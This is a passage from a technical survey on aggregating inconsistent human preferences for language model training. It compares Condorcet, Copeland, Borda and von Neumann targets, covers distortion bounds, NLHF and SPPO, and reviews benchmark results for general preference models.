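A Condorcet winner makes the search faster. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) studies a learner that acts on random draws from its current beliefs about the matrix. The paper sums the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies, over T queries. If the equilibrium is unique, the sum grows no faster than √T. If the equilibrium is also a single option for each player, which in a preference matrix means a Condorcet winner, the sum grows no faster than ln T. Without a Condorcet winner, the learner has to keep refining the probabilities, and an error of about 1/√t after t queries adds up to about √T over the run. The proof assumes normally distributed outcomes instead of wins and losses.

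All these results concern totals or averages, but a service that shows users its current policy also needs that policy to be good at each moment. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose current lotteries approach an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√t, which is the best possible apart from its dependence on the number of options. The algorithm recomputes its lotteries only about ln t times, so it would suit a developer who collects judgments in large batches.

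Hait and colleagues also show why a learner can't simply drop bad responses. Suppose A always beats B and ties with C, while B narrowly beats C. Although B always loses to A, it is the only response that beats C, so a learner that stops querying B can't find out whether always giving C would be safe. Their algorithm therefore keeps every response's probability above zero.

Some fast rates in this literature apply to a different problem. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves that a learner can keep its total shortfall from the game's value over T rounds to order (ln T)² against any opponent. This would be useful to a developer whose policy is repeatedly compared with a rival's responses. When the developer chooses both responses, the shortfall is uninformative, because even a terrible lottery has none when paired with itself.

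In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) get similarly slow growth for a problem closer to language model training. They add a penalty to the game, such as one for drifting from a reference policy. The penalty makes the solution change smoothly with the estimated preferences. The loss then scales with the square of the estimation error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

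Their model also reduces how many pairs a learner has to query. It describes each response by d features and computes the preference between two responses from a d × d table of weights, which can represent cycles. Ten features require 45 weights however many responses there are, so a learner can predict the result for pairs it has never compared. The guarantee assumes that the model is correct and that the available responses cover the features well. It also applies to the solution of the penalized game, which can lose to some responses by more than a true von Neumann winner would. As the penalty weakens, the bound on regret rises until it is no better than the usual √T.

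### The four query patterns compared

The last column of this table gives approximate numbers of queries for the five-response example, at a 5% error rate.

| Target | Pairs that matter | Role of margins | Effect of near-ties | Five-response example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | The winner against every rival, or one loss for each response | Only the direction counts | Costly between the best responses, harmless between weak ones | 70, to show there is none |
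| Copeland winner | The leader's wins and enough losses for each rival, which can mean nearly every pair | Only the direction counts | Costly wherever a reversal could change the leader | 230 |
| Borda winner | Each leading response against random opponents, weak ones included | Every margin counts equally | Harmless within a pair, costly between two average scores | 13,600 for each leading response |
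| Von Neumann winner, exact | Every pair with a member of the support | The margins determine the probabilities | Harmless within a pair, costly when a response only just misses the support | 50,000 |
| Von Neumann winner, approximate | The same pairs, or all pairs if the support is unknown | Needed only to within the tolerance ε | Mostly harmless | 12,000, to win at least 45% against any response |

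The 12,000 queries are enough to guarantee the result, while the other figures are minimums that exclude the queries a learner needs to find the right pairs. The table therefore overstates how many queries the approximate search needs relative to the others. The approximate search also spreads its queries evenly over all ten pairs, so the answers can be used for other targets. With 1,200 queries on each pair, the 60–40 majorities that decide the Copeland winner would be beyond reasonable doubt. The Borda winner would remain uncertain, because its lead over responses 2 and 3 is only 0.0125, about the size of the sampling error in the difference.

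## Which target fits a policy trained on inconsistent overseers?

Each of the four targets guarantees something different to the people who will read the policy's answers. Which guarantee is worth having depends mostly on why the overseers are inconsistent.

### The case for each target

A language model gives every possible response some probability, so a target that is itself a distribution suits it well. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for the von Neumann winner, or maximal lottery, partly for this reason. They add that no other policy is preferred to it on average, and that near-copies of a response don't shift probability between groups of responses. They also cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt that the maximal lottery is the only rule of its kind to satisfy probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no ordinary voting rule for three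 or more options can meet all of the original conditions, which are reasonable requirements such as that the choice between two options should depend only on how people compare those two.

The guarantee of not losing on average is most useful when the policy faces real challengers, such as a rival company's model. A user who sees one answer has no challenger to compare it with. For that user, the lottery offers something closer to legitimacy, since no majority would rather have had any single response every time. The guarantee is also modest, because response 4 in the five-response example does better than the lottery against a random opponent.

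The Borda winner depends on the size of each majority. Most developers already aim for it without having decided to, because a reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks responses in Borda order. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives a condition under which Borda order is also the order of average value. This holds when each person's value for a response is a shared average plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, subject to mild conditions on that distribution. The condition fails when some responses divide people more than others.

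A large majority can prefer a response without feeling strongly about it. When each person has a fixed ranking, a response's Borda score is the average of its percentiles in those rankings, so someone who badly needs a response adds no more to its score than someone who ranks it equally high but only mildly prefers it.

Borda scores can also reward dishonest answers. In the earlier example with three colors, suppose the two people who put red first really rank blue second and green last. If everyone answers honestly, blue wins with a Borda score of 0.8 against 0.7 for red. If those two claim to prefer green to blue, blue's score falls to 0.6 and red wins. Blue would still be the Condorcet, Copeland and von Neumann winner, although false answers can change the winner under each of these targets in other cases.

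Condorcet and Copeland winners have the advantage of being single responses (leaving ties aside), so users who ask the same question get the same answer, and the developer can explain the choice by listing the comparisons it won. Both targets also tolerate badly calibrated probabilities, because only the direction of each majority matters. Shi and colleagues show that when a Condorcet winner exists, training by a preference game still finds it if the preference model gets every direction right, however wrong its probabilities are. When there is no Condorcet winner, staying inside the Smith set also requires the model's probabilities for a over b and for b over a to add up to 1, which several preference models in use don't guarantee.

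The Copeland target is no help in a cycle of three, because all three responses tie.

### How much value can each target lose?

A developer may care less about majorities than about how satisfied users are on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the gap between the two. They define a method's distortion as

average value of the best available policy / average value of the policy the method produces,

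taken in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the value they could have had.

The analysis assumes that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and answers queries according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds that a user chooses one response over another are β times the difference in the values that user assigns them, with the same β for everyone. Values can differ between users in any way. The bounds below apply when the number of queries is unlimited.

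If each user answers only one query, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2), where σ(β) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)).

The numerator measures how fast a user's probability of choosing a response rises with small differences in value, and the denominator measures how much it rises over the full range from 0 to 1. Because the curve flattens, mild preferences get more votes relative to their strength than strong ones do.

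Suppose β is 5. A fifth of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Members of the minority almost always vote for a, and members of the majority vote against it 62% of the time, so every comparison splits evenly to within a tenth of a percentage point. The average value of a is 0.20 and that of every other response is 0.08, but the votes don't show which response is the valuable one.

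The von Neumann winner achieves the best possible guarantee. By definition it at least ties with the response of highest average value, and a tie means their average values differ by at most the factor above. The same reasoning applies to a Condorcet winner, if one exists. For Borda, the proof by Gölz and colleagues applies the factor twice, so the limit is the factor squared. They don't analyze the Copeland winner, but their inequality gives it the same limit as Borda if there are no ties. A Copeland winner must either beat the most valuable response or beat some other response that does, because otherwise the most valuable response would have more wins. In the second case, the factor applies once for each of the two wins, which gives its square.

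| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion limit, Condorcet or von Neumann winner | Distortion limit, Copeland or Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The limits get worse as users become more reliable, because a user who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is. Borda's true worst case may be lower than the limit in the table, but for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the von Neumann figure.

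The gap widens when training must keep the policy close to a reference policy, as it usually must. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a policy toward the von Neumann winner, keeps the same guarantee against any policy within the permitted distance. The distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and so can that of DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

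In a version of their example with β set to 10, almost everyone values response c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one user in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. In a direct comparison, 73% choose a over b. Against c, b wins 0.0245% of the time and a only 0.0223%, so if nearly all queries involve c, b gets a higher fitted score than a. Suppose the reference policy almost never produces c and the distance limit keeps c rare. RLHF then moves the policy toward b, and the average value falls from about 0.1 to about 0.0002.

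NLHF keeps its guarantee however the developer samples pairs, provided every pair has some chance of being queried. For RLHF, the distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are chosen together instead of independently, and adaptive query rules choose them together. But the example above is extreme, since c has to be sampled about 22,000 times as often as a or b. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the queried responses come from the reference policy, which is much closer to common practice. A worst-case bound also doesn't show which target gives more value in an ordinary population.

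### Three inconsistent overseers

The table below applies the four targets to three cycles with different causes. In each, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

| Target | One noisy judge | One judge, three criteria | Three groups of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | none | none | none |
| Copeland winner | all three tie | all three tie | all three tie |
| Borda winner | A | all three tie | B |
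| Von Neumann winner | A 3/7, B 1/7, C 3/7 | 1/3 each | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |

#### One noisy judge with a true ranking

The first judge's true ranking is A, then B, then C, and the judge gets each comparison right 80% of the time. The developer asks about each pair five times. A beats B 4–1 and B beats C 4–1, but by bad luck C beats A 3–2.

The Borda count correctly picks A, because it uses all the evidence and only a single vote goes against A. The von Neumann lottery gives C, the worst response, as much probability as A, because it counts C's narrow win as a real majority. This is a serious objection to using the lottery on thin data.

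The reply is that the mistake comes from the estimated margins and disappears with more queries. Fifteen more judgments on A and C would put A ahead 98% of the time, and A would then be the sole von Neumann winner. Searching for a Condorcet winner has an advantage here, because finding none prompts the developer to query again. More queries don't correct errors that the judge repeats every time.

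With enough queries, all four targets agree for this judge, as they do whenever a judge's probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and one response beats all the others. Under weak stochastic transitivity, the Borda winner may not rank first, as in the earlier example from Xing. The Condorcet winner is therefore the right target for a single judge with a true ranking, though the Borda winner is a sensible provisional choice while the data are sparse.

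#### One judge who weighs three criteria

The second judge compares responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and picks whichever wins on two of the three. Suppose the judge would score the responses like this, out of 10:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 7 | 15 |

C beats A because it leads by one point on brevity and one on tone, even though it trails by seven on accuracy. The pairwise answers are symmetrical, so neither more queries of this kind nor a different target can reveal that C is inaccurate. The von Neumann winner gives C a third of the probability. If the candidates include a copy of A, the Copeland and Borda targets do worse and pick C outright.

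The developer has to ask different questions. Separate queries on each criterion would show that C comes last on accuracy, and a few numerical ratings would show by how much. If accuracy is a requirement, the developer can drop C before comparing anything else, and A then beats B. This takes about three times as many queries, but the result no longer depends on how the developer breaks the cycle.

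Some evidence suggests that omitting the criterion from the training data does harm. *Distributional Preference Learning* describes a test on a dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Each test pair contained a safe response and a harmful one elicited by a trick prompt. A reward model trained on both halves, with no label showing which criterion applied, scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments.

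The paper's proposed remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response and judge the response by the low end. This cut the rate to 13% without lowering accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions by more than two points. It's a useful fallback when nobody recorded the criterion.

#### Three groups of users

In the third case, everyone has a firm ranking:

- 40% of users rank the responses A-B-C;
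- 35% rank them B-C-A;
- 25% rank them C-A-B.

A therefore beats B 65–35, B beats C 75–25, and C beats A 60–40.

B has the highest Borda score, at 0.55. If the policy always gives B, 35% of users get their favorite, 40% their second choice and 25% their last. Under the von Neumann lottery, the average user has a 34.5% chance of getting their favorite, a 31% chance of their second choice and a 34.5% chance of their last. If every user values a favorite at 1, a last choice at 0 and a second choice at the same number in between, B gives more value on average than the lottery.

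Despite B's advantage, the 25% who rank it last get their last choice every time, and 65% of users would rather have A. The lottery spreads the bad outcomes across groups, so every group gets its favorite at least a fifth of the time. Neither result shows that one target is better in general. A developer who wants the highest average, and has reason to think that people's rankings reflect similar stakes, should prefer Borda. The lottery makes more sense if the stakes are unknown, or if it matters that no majority can object.

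### Does a lottery protect minorities?

Liu and colleagues see the lottery as a way to preserve minority preferences. If there is no Condorcet winner and no exact tie, a policy trained on this target gives several responses, while a reward-based policy with no distance limit gives only one. In their model of random rankings, long lists usually meet both conditions.

However, a lottery that mixes several responses doesn't necessarily give each group a fair share. In the case above, the favorite of the 35% group gets 20% of the probability and the favorite of the 25% group gets 30%, because the shares depend on the margins between pairs of responses, not on how many people like each response best. And if there are only two responses and 51% of people prefer one, the lottery always picks that one.

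Shi and colleagues consider a stricter standard called preference matching. With Bradley-Terry preferences, it requires each response's probability to be proportional to exp(score), so if preferences between two responses split 51–49, the policy should give them 51% and 49% of the time. They prove that no payoff in a preference game can guarantee that this target policy is the only equilibrium, assuming that two identical responses earn a fixed payoff and that the payoff between two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities.

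A suitable payoff exists if it can depend on the number of possible responses, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown. A modified version of RLHF can match preferences under the Bradley-Terry model. But matching isn't always desirable. If 49% of overseers prefer a false answer, a matching policy will give it 49% of the time.

None of this helps a minority with a great deal at stake. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and value the information at 1, while the other 80% find it a slight nuisance, at −0.05. Mentioning the grant has an average value of +0.16, but users vote 80–20 against it. With only two responses, all four targets follow the majority, so switching targets can't solve the problem.

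A developer could try to infer from the votes how much people care, but the paper proves that no method can always recover the order of average values from pairwise choices. Recovering that order would require other information, such as ratings or a record of who is answering. Giving intense preferences more weight would also give a group with extreme views more influence than its numbers justify.

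A better target may be a policy that knows something about the user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that NLHF's guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it. If two types of user are equally common, and each values a different response at 1 and the other at 0, any fixed lottery over the two responses has an average value of 1/2, whereas a policy that can tell the types apart can reach 1. Their method learns one policy that depends on group membership, and within every listed group, no single lottery is preferred to it by more than a small margin. The groups may overlap, and each user has to answer only one query.

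Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and to measure how satisfied each group was. For the worst-off of six groups, the method's distortion averaged 1.08 (lower is better), compared with 1.28 for a single population-wide lottery. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so the population-wide lottery was worse for some group than ignoring preferences. It raised satisfaction overall but lowered it for several groups. The researchers deliberately included some groups with unusual tastes, so the method's benefit might be smaller for groups chosen another way.

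The query rule draws one response from the current policy and the other uniformly from the rest. With m responses, the proven number of queries needed for a given accuracy is lower than with random pairs by a factor of m/2, or 15 for 30 responses. The measured benefit was small with few options. When the simulated tasters made some random errors, the worst group's distortion was 1.093 with this rule and 1.105 with random pairs.

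Knowing each user's group would also remove the problem in the three-group case. But the developer has to know which groups to look for, and some users may not want to reveal theirs.

### Different answers to the same question

Two people who ask the same question may reasonably expect the same answer, especially on matters like eligibility for a benefit. When preferences form a cycle, a von Neumann winner will often give them different answers. A partial reply to this objection is that language models already vary their answers, and many questions have more than one good answer.

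In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether responses to value-laden local questions were acceptable. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged three responses, rating each response separately. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

Chua and colleagues interpret the share of prompts with two or more acceptable responses as a sign that different cultural frames support different answers. That share alone is weak evidence, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each rating had been random and independent at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more acceptable responses. The study does show that single-winner targets often discard answers that people would have accepted.

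A pairwise judgment shows which response is better but not whether either is good enough, so a lottery may include responses that most people find unacceptable. The developer could remove those by first asking whether each response is acceptable, so that the policy varies only among the rest.

If all users must get the same answer, the developer could draw it once from the lottery. The procedure is fair before the draw, but whichever response is drawn, a majority will prefer another. In a cycle, this is true of every response, including the Borda winner.

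### Missing candidates and correct answers

All four targets depend on which responses the developer compares, and none can yield a good response if every candidate is poor. As the examples with copies showed, adding a response can easily change the Borda or Copeland winner. But a Condorcet winner keeps its status unless the new response beats or ties with it, and a von Neumann winner remains one unless the new response beats the lottery. The developer can check this last condition by comparing the new response with random draws from the lottery. About 400 queries give the win rate to within five percentage points.

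Preferences are also a poor guide when a question has one correct answer. If 60% of overseers favor a confident but wrong answer, more queries only repeat their mistake, and none of the four targets corrects it. A developer who can check answers another way, such as by running code or asking an expert, should use that check to exclude wrong answers and use preferences to choose among the rest.

It isn't always obvious which questions have a single correct answer. Chua and colleagues give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Overseers might disagree indefinitely about which year is right. A response that explained both dates would probably satisfy most of them, but a query rule can find it only if someone adds it to the candidates.

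## How is this done with language models, and does it help?

The query rules described so far keep a record for every response or every pair, but a language model can produce far more responses than such a record could hold. Developers therefore sample responses from the policy and rely on the network to generalize from them to similar ones.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In NLHF, the overseers' judgments first go into a preference model. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define this as a network that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that the first is better. Because it gives no response a score of its own, it can represent cycles. The target is the policy with the best win rate against its worst opponent, which is the von Neumann winner. One round of training has four steps:

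1. Draw a response to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Draw a second response from an opponent policy.
3. Ask the preference model how likely the first response is to win.
4. Use that probability as the reward for the first response, and adjust the policy to make high-reward responses more likely.

Munos and colleagues offer two choices of opponent. Nash-MD uses a mixture of the current policy and the initial model, and Nash-EMA uses a running average of the policy's past parameters.

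The current policy therefore determines which pairs the preference model judges, but not which pairs people judge, because people gave their answers before this training began. For the policy to determine which pairs people judge, a developer would have to send its new samples to annotators and retrain the preference model between batches.

Sampling from the policy also means that training hardly ever tests unlikely responses, even though the target's guarantee covers them in theory. If the policy gives a response a probability of 1 in 10,000, about one in 2,000 batches of five samples will include it.

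Munos and colleagues illustrate the von Neumann winner with three kinds of user, each of whom cares about only one pair of options. The first kind prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. If they make up 32%, 34% and 34% of users, a policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward always gives A. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, it always gives B. The von Neumann winner changes only slightly, from a mix of 34% A, 34% B and 32% C to one of 33% A, 33% B and 34% C.

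### What the penalty does to the equilibrium

In practice, NLHF includes the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. Let W(π,π′) be the average probability that a response from policy π beats one from policy π′, and let μ be the reference model. The first player chooses π to maximize, and the second chooses π′ to minimize,

W(π,π′) − τ × KL(π,μ) + τ × KL(π′,μ).

Here KL(π,μ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the penalty makes the equilibrium unique, even when the original game has several. Economists call this solution a quantal response equilibrium. It satisfies

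π(y) proportional to μ(y) × exp(win rate of y against π / τ).

Zeng and colleagues give the same formula for standard RLHF, with a fixed reward in place of the win rate. In the game, the win rate depends on the policy itself.

Under the formula, a Condorcet winner no longer gets all the probability. Suppose A beats B 75–25 and the reference model produces A only 10% of the time. The equilibrium produces A 58% of the time when τ is 0.1 and 94% when τ is 0.05.

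The penalty can also change which response gets the largest share. In the five-response example, with a uniform reference policy and τ at 0.1, responses 1 to 5 get about 22%, 21%, 22%, 24% and 11%. Response 4 gets the most, although the exact von Neumann winner gives it zero probability. A very strong penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference that each response's win rate against the policy is practically its Borda score against the reference model's responses. So a developer who trains on the preference game with a strong penalty is aiming for something closer to Borda.

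The guarantee weakens too. From the definition of the equilibrium, a response b can beat the penalized policy with probability at most

1/2 + τ × ln(1/μ(b)).

For a 100-word text in which the reference model gives each word a probability of one half, the logarithm is about 69. Even if τ is only 0.01, the limit is 119%, which rules out nothing because it is above 100%. The guarantee is useful only against policies that stay fairly close to the reference model.

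### One update in numbers

The basic update multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × its win rate against the current policy), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Nash-MD first mixes the current policy with the reference, by raising the current policy's probabilities to the power 1 − ητ and the reference's to the power ητ, then multiplying them. It then applies the same update to the mixture, with win rates measured against the mixture.

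Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and the policy gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. Their win rates against this policy are 50%, 45% and 55%, so C gains because it beats the overused A. With η at 2, τ at 0.1 and an even reference, one step gives:

| | A | B | C | Distance from an even lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0.082 |
| After a basic update | 39.9% | 27.1% | 33.1% | 0.091 |
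| After a Nash-MD update | 38.6% | 28.3% | 33.2% | 0.073 |

The basic update moves the policy around the even lottery and slightly outward. Repeated updates therefore spiral, and only the average of the policies approaches the von Neumann winner, as with sparring. Using that average would require storing every past model. With Nash-MD, the latest policy itself approaches the penalized equilibrium. The proof by Munos and colleagues assumes a separate probability for each response, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

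### Self-play

Sparring uses two learners, which is demanding when each is a large language model. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one learner is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two copies that start out identical face the same losses, make the same updates and remain identical.

In practice, Swamy and colleagues' method samples several outputs from one policy, compares every pair, and uses each output's share of wins as its reward. They tested it on continuous control tasks, not on language models. When they combined subpopulations whose preferences formed a cycle, their method consistently found the von Neumann winner, while a method based on a reward model always settled on a single behavior.

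They liken reward models to Copeland winners rather than Borda winners, but the two methods give the same ranking in their example because every preference is either certain or evenly split.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts the idea to language models under the name SPPO. Each iteration samples K responses to a prompt and estimates each one's win rate against the K samples. It then trains the next policy to minimize the average of

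[ln(new probability / current probability) − η × (win rate − 1/2)]².

Minimizing this gives roughly the basic update above. With five samples per prompt, there are ten pairs to judge. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes SPPO as a case of NLHF in which the current policy is its own reference. Using the current policy as the reference limits the size of each step, but it doesn't keep the policy close to a fixed reference over many steps. SPPO's convergence proof applies to the average policy across iterations, while developers normally deploy the last one.

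The judge in SPPO is usually another model too. *S-SPPO* (2026), which adjusts each preference margin for how similar the two responses are in meaning, mentions PairRM, a ready-made model that compares two texts.

### A preference model that can represent cycles

A model that reads two responses at once must run separately on every pair, or 435 times for 30 responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that needs only one run per response. It turns each response into a vector, a list of 2k numbers in k blocks of two. Within one block, if a has the numbers (a₁, a₂) and b has (b₁, b₂), the log-odds of preferring a to b are

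a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

With several blocks, the model adds up their contributions, giving each a weight that can depend on the prompt. The product is skew-symmetric: swapping a and b reverses its sign. The predicted probabilities that a is preferred to b and that b is preferred to a therefore always add up to 1.

If the second number is 1 for every response, the product is a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. A cycle needs vectors that point in different directions. Put three responses a third of a turn apart on a circle:

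- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.50, 0.87)
- C = (−0.50, −0.87)

For A over B, the product is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.50) = 0.87. For B over C, it is (−0.50) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.50) = 0.87. For C over A, it is (−0.50) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. Each response therefore beats the next with probability 0.70. Giving the block a weight of 0.8 lowers this probability to two thirds, matching the example with three overseers.

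One block can't represent a cycle together with a Condorcet winner that beats every response in it. In a single block, a response beats those whose vectors lie less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own. If D beats A, B and C, their vectors all lie within the half-turn counterclockwise from D's. Within that half-turn, each response beats those farther counterclockwise, so A, B and C can't form a cycle.

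*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that two or more blocks can represent some such cases, but that for any fixed number of blocks, there are cycles that the model can't represent together with a response that beats everything in them. The paper's Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model adds an ordinary score to the vector, so a response can beat everything in a cycle, however complicated the cycle is.

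### Tests on constructed cycles

To test their model, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that form a cycle when the criterion varies between pairs. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. They then labeled each pair using its own criterion.

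On four datasets of this kind, with 216 to 363 instances each, the general preference model predicted every preference correctly. A Bradley-Terry model got 50.0% right on one dataset and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the others. A ranking can match only two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the highest score it can get over complete cycles is 66.7%. The Bradley-Terry model came close to that on three datasets, though Zhang and colleagues compare its performance with random guessing.

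The perfect score shows that the model can learn cycles when the data contain them. It isn't evidence that overseers have cyclic preferences, because no one gave these judgments; the researchers created them by choosing the triples and switching the criterion. They also trained the model for 50 passes over the data and tested it on other comparisons from the same datasets. Because every triple in the data is a cycle, the model never has to distinguish a stable cycle from an error, which is the hard part with real overseers.

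*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds a fourth response that beats the three in the cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75%, the level expected from a model that has learned which response wins but is at chance within the cycle. It then rose toward 100% as the models learned the cycle. HRC learned the winner sooner than a two-block general preference model and ended up more accurate. A one-block model failed to learn the cycle.

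Results on ordinary data suggest that much of the benefit doesn't come from modeling cycles. On RewardBench, where each test pair has a designated better answer, the general preference model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Separate pairs contain no cycles, so the gain must have another source, such as the extra flexibility of vectors.

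### Does training on such a model give better answers?

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO, using either a Bradley-Terry model or a general preference model as the judge. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' answers with a fixed set of reference answers on AlpacaEval. After three iterations with 8-billion-parameter judges, the plain win rate was 40.9% with the Bradley-Terry model and 41.6% with the general preference model. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the advantage of longer answers, was lower with the general preference model, at 39.5% compared with 42.6%. The small gain in the plain rate may therefore reflect longer answers.

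Win rates also depend heavily on the evaluator. GPT-4o-mini gave the policy trained on the general preference model a plain win rate of 63.4%, about 22 points higher than GPT-4-Turbo did. Win rates from papers that used different evaluators are therefore not comparable.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its method, GPRL, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses from the current policy at every step and favors those that score above the group's average. GPRL samples eight responses per prompt and calculates how well each does against the other seven within each block of the general preference model. It rescales the results so that every block has the same spread, then adds them across blocks. If one block starts to dominate, a drift controller reduces its weight.

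The policy again started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the judges during training had 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4-Turbo scored the results:

| Training method | Judge during training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 42.6% | 1,948 |
| SPPO | General preference model | 39.5% | 2,385 |
| GRPO | Bradley-Terry | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| GPRL, one block | General preference model | 44.2% | 1,738 |
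| GPRL, three blocks rescaled together | General preference model | 52.3% | 2,104 |
| GPRL, three blocks, no drift controller | General preference model | 52.8% | 1,742 |
| GPRL, full method | General preference model | 56.5% | 1,600 |

Fresh samples can't explain the 14.6-point gap between GPRL and GRPO, because both methods use them. With a Bradley-Terry judge, GRPO did no better than SPPO, which collects its samples in batches.

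The ability to represent a cycle probably explains little of the gap either. Umer and colleagues treat one block as equivalent to a Bradley-Terry reward, but one block can represent a cycle of three, and it scored only 2.3 points above GRPO. Most of the improvement came from adding blocks, rescaling them separately and controlling drift, which together keep the policy from improving one quality, such as length, while making others worse. More blocks can also represent a cycle among responses that all lose to a winner, so cycles may also have contributed. A model with three ordinary scores, rescaled in the same way, would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't test one.

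Without the length adjustment, GPRL's lead over GRPO in win rate falls from 14.6 points to 7.8. GPRL also scored higher on MT-Bench, with 8.33 against 7.69. On Arena-Hard, its win rate was 1.3% against 0.8%, a difference of two or three questions out of 500.

HRC's gains are smaller. On RewardBench 2, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports 57.6% for HRC with a 2-billion-parameter network, compared with 56.4% for the best general preference model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter network, the figures were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. HRC's vectors learned some of the consistent ranking meant for the separate score, so these gains are not clearly due to modeling cycles.

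The paper then used HRC as the judge in a modified SPPO that, at iteration t, gives the score a weight of 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part a weight of 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first iteration and only 0.42 in the third, against 1.58 for the score. With the smaller judge, this method reached a 46.8% win rate on an earlier version of Arena-Hard, scored by GPT-4-Turbo. Standard SPPO reached 40.9% with a Bradley-Terry judge and 42.1% with a general preference model. The modified method also beat standard SPPO with the same HRC judge while giving cycles less weight, which is hard to reconcile with cycles being the main source of improvement.

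A benchmark with a fixed opponent also can't show whether a policy has reached the von Neumann winner. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If the reference answer is always B, a policy that always gives A wins every comparison, while the von Neumann winner, an even lottery over the three, wins only half. Some of these methods don't target exactly the von Neumann winner. Zhang and colleagues also propose an algorithm that uses log-odds instead of probabilities as the payoff, which would change the lottery in the five-response example. GPRL also changes the payoff, by rescaling each block.

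### Guarantees for an online learner

Lee and colleagues, whose feature-based preference model appeared earlier, prove regret bounds for the penalized game. Their learner computes the equilibrium from its current estimates. For each pair, it then draws one response from that equilibrium, which is the policy meant for deployment, and the other from a separate exploration policy.

With d features, the total regret over T queries is at most of order

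d⁴ (ln T)² / (τC) or d² √(T/C), whichever is lower,

leaving out a logarithmic factor in the second bound and some constants in both. C measures how well the exploration policy covers the features, and it can't exceed 1/d. With ten features, d⁴/C is at least 100,000, so the first bound says little about a budget of a few thousand queries. The regret also counts only the equilibrium policy. If live users see both responses, it leaves out the cost of showing them the exploratory one.

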